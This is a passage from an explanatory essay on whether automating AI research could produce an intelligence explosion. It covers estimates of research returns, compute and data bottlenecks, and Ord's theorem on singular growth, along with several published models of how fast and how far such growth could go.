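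The most serious problem is that compute and software have improved together. More compute lets researchers run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may be due to the added compute. Some ideas also work well only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when training compute is high than when it is low. If compute stopped growing, r would probably be lower than estimates based on historical data.

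Ho and Whitfill calculate how large this effect could be using Cobb–Douglas, a standard economic formula in which each input matters in proportion to its share of spending. If compute takes two-thirds of the research budget and stays fixed, growth in AI labour has only a third of the effect that growth in both would have. This cuts every estimate of r to a third. The language-model figure falls from 1.89 to 0.63 and the computer-vision figure from 1.26 to 0.42, so research would slow down in both cases. Eth and Davidson also lowered r for fixed hardware, but only by half, which would still bring the language-model figure down to 0.95.

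Jones's equation may also fail when research effort grows very quickly. Economists developed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) shows that an r above 1 may not be enough if AI researchers multiply faster than anyone finds ways to divide the work among them.

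Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to get better evidence. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. Another would test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still help in large ones. The results would show how much compute the research loop needs, but the largest tests would cost as much as training a leading model. For now, r could be above or below 1 with compute fixed, and the estimates above 1 mostly come from data in which compute was growing.

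### When AI does only part of the research

All of these estimates describe what would happen after AI takes over every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period when AI is still taking over tasks one by one. It splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Each has its own returns to research effort, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

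Faster progress in AI's efficiency can't make up for a lack of progress in its capability, or vice versa. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI needs very little compute for the tasks it can do, but the tasks that still need people slow down the research. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed amount of compute has to cover all of them.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is based on efficiency rising about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading AI companies rose about 2.4-fold. It counts only staff as research effort. Counting compute as well, using Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, would lower it to about 0.8.

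No public list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. He therefore estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that the test tasks resemble real AI research and that length is what makes a task hard to automate. But a short task may still be hard to automate if it requires judging which problems matter.

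Tadepalli drew values for all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times, and both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker return in 80 percent of draws. Measuring efficiency progress precisely would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, compared with 24 percent for measuring everything else precisely.

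### Several feedback loops at once

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to find the threshold in a more general way. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent. They treat each route by which a better A affects the rate of further discovery as a separate loop. They multiply the elasticities along each route to get the strength of that loop, then add the strengths to get the total feedback. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1.

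In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, a 1 percent rise in A speeds up discovery through two loops. It directly raises the rate of discovery by 1 − β, or 0.5 percent. It also increases the number of AI researchers by 1 percent, which adds another 0.6 percent. The total is 1.1 percent, so progress accelerates. If a 1 percent rise in A increased useful research effort by only 0.5 percent, perhaps because people still did much of the work, the second loop would add 0.3 percent. The total would be 0.8 percent, and progress would slow.

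They also write the condition as a product of three numbers that researchers could measure separately:

r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1,

where both effects are elasticities. The simple test of whether r is above 1 assumes that the two effects multiply to 1. If they multiply to only 0.5, r would have to be above 2. Of the three numbers, researchers know least about how much a more capable model adds to research effort, which is the main uncertainty when Cunningham and colleagues apply the formula to current systems.

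These elasticities can also change as AI improves. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even eliminating its compute use would only double overall efficiency. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Progress could continue only if AI also learned to improve the other process.

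Other loops run through the economy. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to build still better AI. AI could also help design better chips, which would speed up research on AI software. Two fields can accelerate together even if neither could do so alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software raises the rate of discovery by 0.8 percent in software and 0.3 percent in hardware, and a 1 percent improvement in hardware raises it by 0.8 percent in hardware and 0.3 percent in software. Each field would slow down by itself, because 0.8 is below 1. But when both improve by 1 percent, the rate of discovery in each rises by 1.1 percent, so both accelerate.

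In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research fields that help one another. In general, growth accelerates if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of research in other sectors led to singular growth within six years.

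These wider loops let compute grow, so the assumption that lowers r the most no longer applies. But they are slower, because factories and data centres take years to build. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find that growth can be explosive even if there are tasks AI can't yet do, provided AI takes over those tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

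## What could slow an intelligence explosion before it gathers speed?

Automating research would multiply the number of researchers, but research also needs chips for experiments, data to train models on, and people for any work that AI can't do. If one of these stays scarce, millions of AI researchers might speed up progress only a little, even if past data suggest an r above 1.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two thought AI could easily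 generate ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

Most researchers then working at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. The company researchers had seen recent progress firsthand, but some participants noted that these companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample wasn't random. The counts therefore show which obstacles researchers have in mind but don't measure how much each one would slow progress.

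### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and running them takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments. A larger workforce could partly make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them more carefully or learning more from small ones. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

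Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. A company that wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible will then multiply its compute per researcher by 2^σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. The ratio quadruples if σ is 2, rises by 41 percent if σ is 0.5, and doesn't change if σ is zero. Taxis and drivers are close to this last case, because a firm with ten taxis and ten drivers can't put more taxis on the road by hiring another driver.

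The table below shows how much total research effort rises when the number of AI researchers grows and compute stays fixed. It uses the standard formula F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is compute, L is the number of researchers, and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ. Both inputs start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

| Growth in AI researchers | Research effort if σ = 2 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 |
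|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000-fold | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 2 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means when compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, the usual test applies, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if advances get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu think this condition is fairly implausible. If it held, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

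They then estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Their data set has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips.

This gave a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other. But research may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and those experiments grow as the models do. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the taxi case, in which neither can replace the other.

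The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. For example, if calculations become 10 times cheaper but the largest training run needs 100 times as many, an experiment of that size costs 10 times as much. Over the period studied, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If we go by the falling price of a calculation, this suggests that they were using compute to replace labour, but if we go by the rising price of a large experiment, it suggests that they couldn't do without such experiments.

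Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, that experiments used 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 percent. The size of the ratio doesn't affect σ if it is constant, but changes in it from year to year would. The assumption also makes the number of large experiments the same every year, so the data can't show what companies do when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

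The higher estimate also depends on the choice of data. It falls to 1.49 for the years since 2020, and to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when compute prices are calculated another way.

The main reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same compute can run a thousand times as many tests. This wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion if tests stayed at a thousandth of full size, but AI researchers might keep finding ways to learn from smaller ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs. More efficient training algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they make small experiments and full-size training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

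### Advances that pay off only in large training runs

The transformer, as the previous section mentioned, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Researchers call such advances scale-dependent.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network that was common before the transformer. The real improvement was only 7.9-fold, because the gains partly overlapped.

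However, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of training, from about 8-fold to 29-fold in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Extending the trend gives about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. At the scale of 2023 models, an early transformer's estimated advantage is about 350-fold. Developers also found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate improved efficiency another 3.7-fold by 2023. The transformer and this better balance account for about 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings in efficiency that they could reconstruct.

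So efficiency can appear to rise every year without anyone finding a new algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which each word activates only part of the network. Their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at exactly twice that of an ordinary transformer. The 63 percent annual gain would stop if training runs stopped growing.

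These figures are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The estimates for 2023 extend the measured trends to training runs many thousands of times larger, so a small error in a trend becomes a large error in the estimates. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and everything else invented after 2023.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that scale-dependent advances inflate estimates of r for research with fixed compute by an amount that depends on how companies measure progress. Comparing every new model with an LSTM credits the transformer with more progress each year as compute grows, while comparing it with the company's own previous algorithms counts only what is new. Davidson thinks companies probably compare new algorithms with their previous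 ones every few months, when compute has had little time to grow, so he expects the error to be small.

In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ calculations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the larger training run, the company trains a model with the new algorithms and only 10²⁵ calculations. If the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations to match that model, the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient at fixed compute.

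Even this fairly mild correction could decide whether progress accelerates. Because r compares growth rates, replacing a 3.3-fold gain with a 2.5-fold one lowers it by about a quarter, enough to reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.91. More frequent comparisons would need a smaller correction, but AI companies haven't published the data needed to estimate its size. Davidson was more worried two months earlier, when he wrote in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that fixed compute might halve r and could "very plausibly" block an explosion.

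Frequent comparisons also don't measure how larger training runs help researchers discover advances. Researchers may overlook an advance that barely helps at one scale until training runs get bigger. If compute stopped growing, they might find fewer advances than before, however carefully companies measured each one.

On the other hand, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they knew training runs would keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with fixed compute would look for ways to make better use of it, as university groups with few chips already do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that each increase in compute may make a new set of useful algorithms available. If compute grew much further before an explosion began, there might be more left to discover than past progress suggests.

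### Will training data run short?

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. A shortage of text need not stop the research loop, because better algorithms can get the same ability from less data and researchers can reuse data across many experiments. The problem would be more serious if much of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data, which may be harder to keep improving.

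In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that few purely algorithmic changes have had a massive effect in recent years. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and both depend heavily on good data. He thinks better data matters far more than most smaller changes, possibly including Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT contest.

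In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested a similar idea by combining model designs from different years with data sets from different years. The 2019 data came only from web pages that enough Reddit users had recommended. Newer data sets start from much more of the web, and some use a trained filter to predict which text will improve a model. Patel and Han credit data with most of the progress in pretraining, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

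The contribution of better data is still unclear. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web data sets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new data set. Even a large contribution from data might not continue. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, because a filter can only choose from text that already exists. They are more hopeful about data for later training, since AI systems could help design new practice environments.

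Davidson expects training data to become harder to improve once it is as good as the best human work. Until then, companies can filter existing text, pay experts to demonstrate their skills, or have models rebuild software that people wrote. After that, AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. This is possible because checking a solution is often easier than finding it, but producing such examples takes more compute.

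AIs that do research may also have trouble understanding their own inventions. Today's models learned about the transformer from a vast number of explanations, tutorials and programs that people wrote, not just from the original paper. No such material would exist for a design that AI had just invented. Current models need many more examples than people do to learn something new, so they could match human researchers on existing methods and then fall behind on the methods that replace them. Davidson calls this problem a "paradigm tax".

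He still expects progress to accelerate, because he thinks these problems would slow each step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If data problems make each take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months, and each advance still comes faster than the last. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

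The argument fails if data problems get worse with each advance. If they don't delay the first advance but make the second take a third longer and the third 78 percent longer, each takes 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate. Davidson gives no measurements that rule this out, but he notes that data in many areas have already been approaching the level of the best human work. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

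### The last 5 percent of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do everything except a part that takes people 5 days. However fast AI gets, the project still takes at least 5 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 100/5, or 20-fold. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate the benefit of speeding up part of a program, gives the general formula:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

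Here h is the share of the original time taken by work that people still do, and s is how many times faster AI does the rest.

| How much faster AI does its part | People do 20 percent | People do 5 percent | People do 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 times | 4.98 | 19.6 | 91 |
| Instantly | 5 | 20 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, automating the remaining work helps more than making AI faster. If people do 5 percent of the work, speeding AI up from 100 to 1,000 times human speed raises the total speed-up from 16.8 to 19.6. Keeping AI at 100 times human speed but halving the human share to 2.5 percent raises it to 28.8. Halving the share also raises the limit on the total speed-up, however fast AI gets, from 20 to 40. If AI took over half of the remaining human work every year, this limit would double every year. In Davidson, Halperin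 and colleagues' model, continuing automation of this kind makes explosive growth possible.

Even with progress capped at 20 times today's pace, five years of progress would take three months, which would already be an intelligence explosion. To prevent one, the remaining human work would have to take up a much larger share of the time, or grow as AI produced more research. It could grow if people had to review every idea that AI proposed, the weakness that two of Field and colleagues' participants described.

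The work that is hard to automate may not look especially difficult. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Some delays would also remain even if AI did the research, because a long training run takes time no matter who designed it.

### Growth spurts

Progress could also accelerate and then stall, as in the earlier example of a growth spurt, where AI researchers can improve only one of two processes that each use half the training compute. If training starts at 100 units of compute, each doubling of that process's efficiency helps less than the last:

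| Doublings in the efficiency of one process | Total compute needed | Gain in overall efficiency from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 75 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 62.5 | 20 percent |
| 3 | 56.25 | 11 percent |
| 4 | 53.1 | 6 percent |

The AI researchers could double the efficiency of their process faster and faster, but the other process would soon use almost all of the compute. A spurt can also end because an algorithm gets close to its limit. For example, if software already uses chips at 50 percent of their capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

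Because AI is likely to help most with changes that take little time and compute to test, a spurt of progress could begin with better software for running models and fade if network designs didn't improve too. Progress could pick up again if AI learned to improve those designs, so one stall wouldn't show that progress had reached its limit.

### Could AI speed up AI research and little else?

The research loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at medicine, law or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a scenario in which progress accelerates in narrow abilities, such as programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient, while broader abilities improve much more slowly. Computers can often check the results of this narrow work quickly.

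The narrow acceleration could also be self-limiting. AI might become excellent at raising benchmark scores and cutting training costs without finding the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. Or it might find such a breakthrough while trying to raise a benchmark score, and progress would then broaden.

Davidson thinks the second outcome is likely. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, then found it also worked for images and sound. So even if an AI's research skills didn't carry over to other jobs, it could discover a learning method that did. Davidson expects AI eventually to learn new work from as few examples as people need, or fewer. If a thousand people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than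 300 years of experience to learn from.

Getting the right data may be the harder problem. Some skills leave few useful records, and AI can't easily build a realistic simulation of a job if it can't tell whether someone has done the job well. Companies may also refuse to share records that give them an advantage over competitors. Davidson thinks high payments or exclusive agreements could overcome much of this reluctance, and he guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software-driven explosion. That guess depends on a learning method that doesn't exist yet, and on companies agreeing to share data that many of them now protect.

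## How fast could an intelligence explosion go, and where would it end?

If r is above 1 in the equation for fully automated research, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, A would reach infinity after about 15 years. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that this would take 19 months with the values behind Chan and colleagues' 17-month estimate.

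These dates come from a continuous equation, which assumes that every improvement, however small, immediately speeds up research. In reality, someone first has to find the improvement, build it into a model and deploy it. Ord therefore treats the research loop as a series of separate rounds.

### Ord's theorem

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A². A then reaches infinity after one unit of time. Now suppose instead that gains take effect only at the end of each round, which lasts one unit of time, so that A rises by A² per round. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A still grows extremely fast, but it is finite at every date.

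Rounds can also get shorter. Ord's theorem states that growth is singular, meaning that A passes every level by a fixed date, if and only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite time.
- The gains from those rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds have finished by any given date. Each added a finite amount, so A is still finite. If the second condition fails, A never passes some fixed level, no matter how many rounds there are. Growth is not singular in either case. If both conditions hold and all the rounds together take 48 months, then for any level, some round takes A past it, because the gains have no limit. That round ends before month 48. A therefore passes every finite level before month 48, so growth is singular.

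Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If round n takes 1/n months, the loop completes 12,367 rounds in about ten months, but the total time grows without limit as rounds continue. A therefore stays finite on every date, even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 months, infinitely many rounds take just over 100 months in total, and A reaches infinity even if round n adds only 1/n to it.

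Any minimum length for a round therefore rules out singular growth, such as the singularity within six years in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. But it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Li and colleagues studied a version of the equation in which AI researchers always run on software that is a few months old. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values, A never reaches infinity, but its number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Once A had doubled 10 times, it would reach 20 doublings (a million-fold increase) about six months later and 40 doublings (a trillion-fold increase) about six months after that.

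Li and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a loop in which some improvements also help immediately, as a better prompt might. They also show that in their model without a delay, the timing would be hard to predict even if researchers knew λ and β exactly, because improvements arrive at random. If each improvement raises A by 1 percent, A reaches infinity between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90 percent of cases. If each one doubles A, the 90 percent range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. They intend these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

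### Solomonoff's example

Solomonoff (1985) gave an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the speed of this progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years.

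Suppose people spend a fixed amount on AI each year, and that at first this buys a tenth of the human community's capacity. In Solomonoff's equations, the artificial community's capacity then becomes infinite after about 11 years, or about four and a half years with ten times the spending. Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that the equations break down near that date, but he considered at least 100-fold growth very likely within the 11 years.

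Ord gives a simpler version in which AI does all the work of improving chips. Each time chips double in speed, the AI researchers do too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next three take 12, 6 and 3. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until month 48, so infinitely many doublings finish by then.

The last column shows what happens if no doubling can take less than three months:

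| Doublings completed | Increase in chip speed | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16-fold | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 46.5 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 47.95 | 63 |
| 20 | about a million-fold | just under 48 | 93 |

The two versions are identical for the first 45 months. After that, the version with a minimum doubling time settles at four doublings a year, a 16-fold increase each year. A one-month minimum would allow 12 doublings a year, a 4,096-fold increase.

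In this example, each round produces one doubling. If a three-month round could produce two, growth would be 256-fold a year, and if the gain per round kept rising, growth would keep accelerating. So a minimum round length caps the growth rate only if the percentage gain per round is also capped.

### Speeding up while running out of room

Progress can accelerate even when there is little left to gain. Suppose the first round of a loop takes nine months and adds 10 points to some score. Each later round adds half as much as the one before but takes only a third as long:

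| Round | Length (months) | Gain (points) | Points gained per month | Total gain | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 18.75 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 |

Progress per month rises by half each round, but total progress never passes 20, and infinitely many rounds would take only 13.5 months. Progress in the third round is more than twice as fast as in the first, and by the end of that round seven-eighths of the possible gain has been made.

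This loop meets the first condition of Ord's theorem but not the second. By contrast, a loop that gained 10 points every nine months would never speed up, but it would pass any level if it ran long enough. A rising rate of progress therefore doesn't show how much progress remains. Ord similarly argues that whether singular growth happens depends on all the rounds still to come, so past rounds can't prove it or rule it out without strong assumptions about future ones.

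### What sets the length of a round?

Training is one of the main delays when an improvement requires a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a leading model took about three months to train and that the gap between such models was one to two years. Most of that gap therefore went to research and development, some of which can continue while a model trains. If research became ten times faster, a three-month training run would take up a much larger share of the time between models.

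A company could get around this by using efficiency gains to shorten training. When algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time, provided it can still spread the work over all its chips. Forethought roughly estimates that software must double about five times before the pace of research doubles. Using one more doubling to halve training time raises this to six, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, acceleration takes twice as long.

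That calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs as research sped up. The delay is larger if AI takes over research suddenly, while training still takes months. Forethought modelled this case with half the compute used for research and half for continuous retraining. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
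|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles the time an explosion takes if the first run lasts 30 days, and triples it if the run lasts 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion would be unlikely to finish in under ten months if training still took about three months when it began. In all of these cases, growth still becomes infinite in a finite time, because the model lets training time shrink without limit. Ord instead expects training time to reach a minimum, after which growth could no longer become infinite in a finite time.

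Companies can also avoid long training runs by fine-tuning an existing model, giving it better tools, or making it cheaper to run. These improvements take much less time, but Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

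A company could also slow the loop on purpose by moving some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. In Li and colleagues' model, moving a constant share only delays singular growth. With Chan and colleagues' values, growth would slow to an ordinary exponential only if the share kept rising, to 47 percent once A had grown tenfold and 85 percent once it had grown a thousandfold.

### Where progress could stop

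Ord lists several limits that could end an intelligence explosion:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things, and some chaotic systems may be impossible to predict.
- **Physical resources.** The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
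- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make far worse use of its compute than some other design would.
- **Training data.** An AI may have no way to learn skills that people have never put into words, or that depend on context nobody recorded.
- **The AI that starts the process.** It may have weaknesses that stop progress before any of the other limits matter.

Ord's list suggests that an explosion could stop well before it reached the limits of intelligence and produced the near-perfect reasoner people sometimes imagine. It also suggests that explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels. A system could also become so large and complex that further improvements no longer outweighed the strain, even if a better design existed.

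Some of these limits can rise. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven only by software from ones in which AI also improves chip technology and chip production. If software reached its limit on existing chips, better chips, or more of them, could allow further but slower progress. The limit set by training data may also rise. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning can already produce better training examples than people do on some tasks.

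Ord thinks these limits could plausibly divide an explosion into phases, which the chip example can illustrate. At first, people do the research, and A doubles every 24 months. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter, and doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months. Growth is faster than exponential only during this phase. Once rounds can't get any shorter, A keeps doubling every three months, which is exponential growth again, at eight times the original rate. This requires each round to bring the same percentage gain, which Ord considers plausible but doesn't prove. Finally, A approaches a limit and levels off.

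### How many years of progress in one?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to put numbers on such an explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's compute then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. They ran the simulation many times, drawing random values for four quantities:

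| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when AI research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Research labour rises 900-fold at the start, but the median increase in the pace of progress is only 8-fold, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same compute. As software improves, r falls steadily, reaching zero when software can improve no further.

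Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 40 percent chance that it would happen within four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20 percent within one year and 10 percent within four months. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and compute. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI discovers a fundamentally different approach.

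In the median case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump in the pace of software progress. Assuming half of recent AI progress came from software, an 8-fold jump gives four years of overall progress in one year, even if the pace then stays the same. Because r starts at 1.2, each of the first few doublings takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. After a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit, r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow.

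Allowing for retraining hardly changes these results. If AI instead takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30 percent. In that version, r starts higher and software starts further from its limits, because AI has not yet found the easier improvements.

The weakest part of the simulation is its assumption about how far training efficiency is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ calculations, compared with an estimated 10²⁴ for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. They allow for a further gain of 10,000-fold to ten-billion-fold, because an AI could study far more than a person does in a lifetime, learn from better material, and avoid the physical constraints of the brain. These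 guesses go far beyond the historical record. The largest gain Davidson and Houlden cite is a 100-fold improvement in training efficiency over three years.

Their median r depends on the same kinds of judgement as Forethought's earlier estimate. They raise a figure of 1.4 for computer vision to 4, then lower it to 1.2. They also assume that research labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity were well below 1, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, even a 900-fold increase in labour might bring little extra progress.

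Some other forecasts are more modest, and some are more extreme. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 thought AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Davidson and Houlden regard their model as a rough calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

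### Does a distant ceiling matter?

A distant enough limit may make little difference to how an explosion begins. Ord points out that a model of singular growth could fit for only a short time and still describe an enormous range of abilities. If A levelled off after a billion-fold increase, the model could still describe most of that increase accurately, though not where growth ends.

The limits in Davidson and Houlden's simulation are 6 to 16 years away at the ordinary pace of progress. At ten times that pace, AI would reach the nearest limit in about seven months and the farthest in about 19. Even the nearest limit would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

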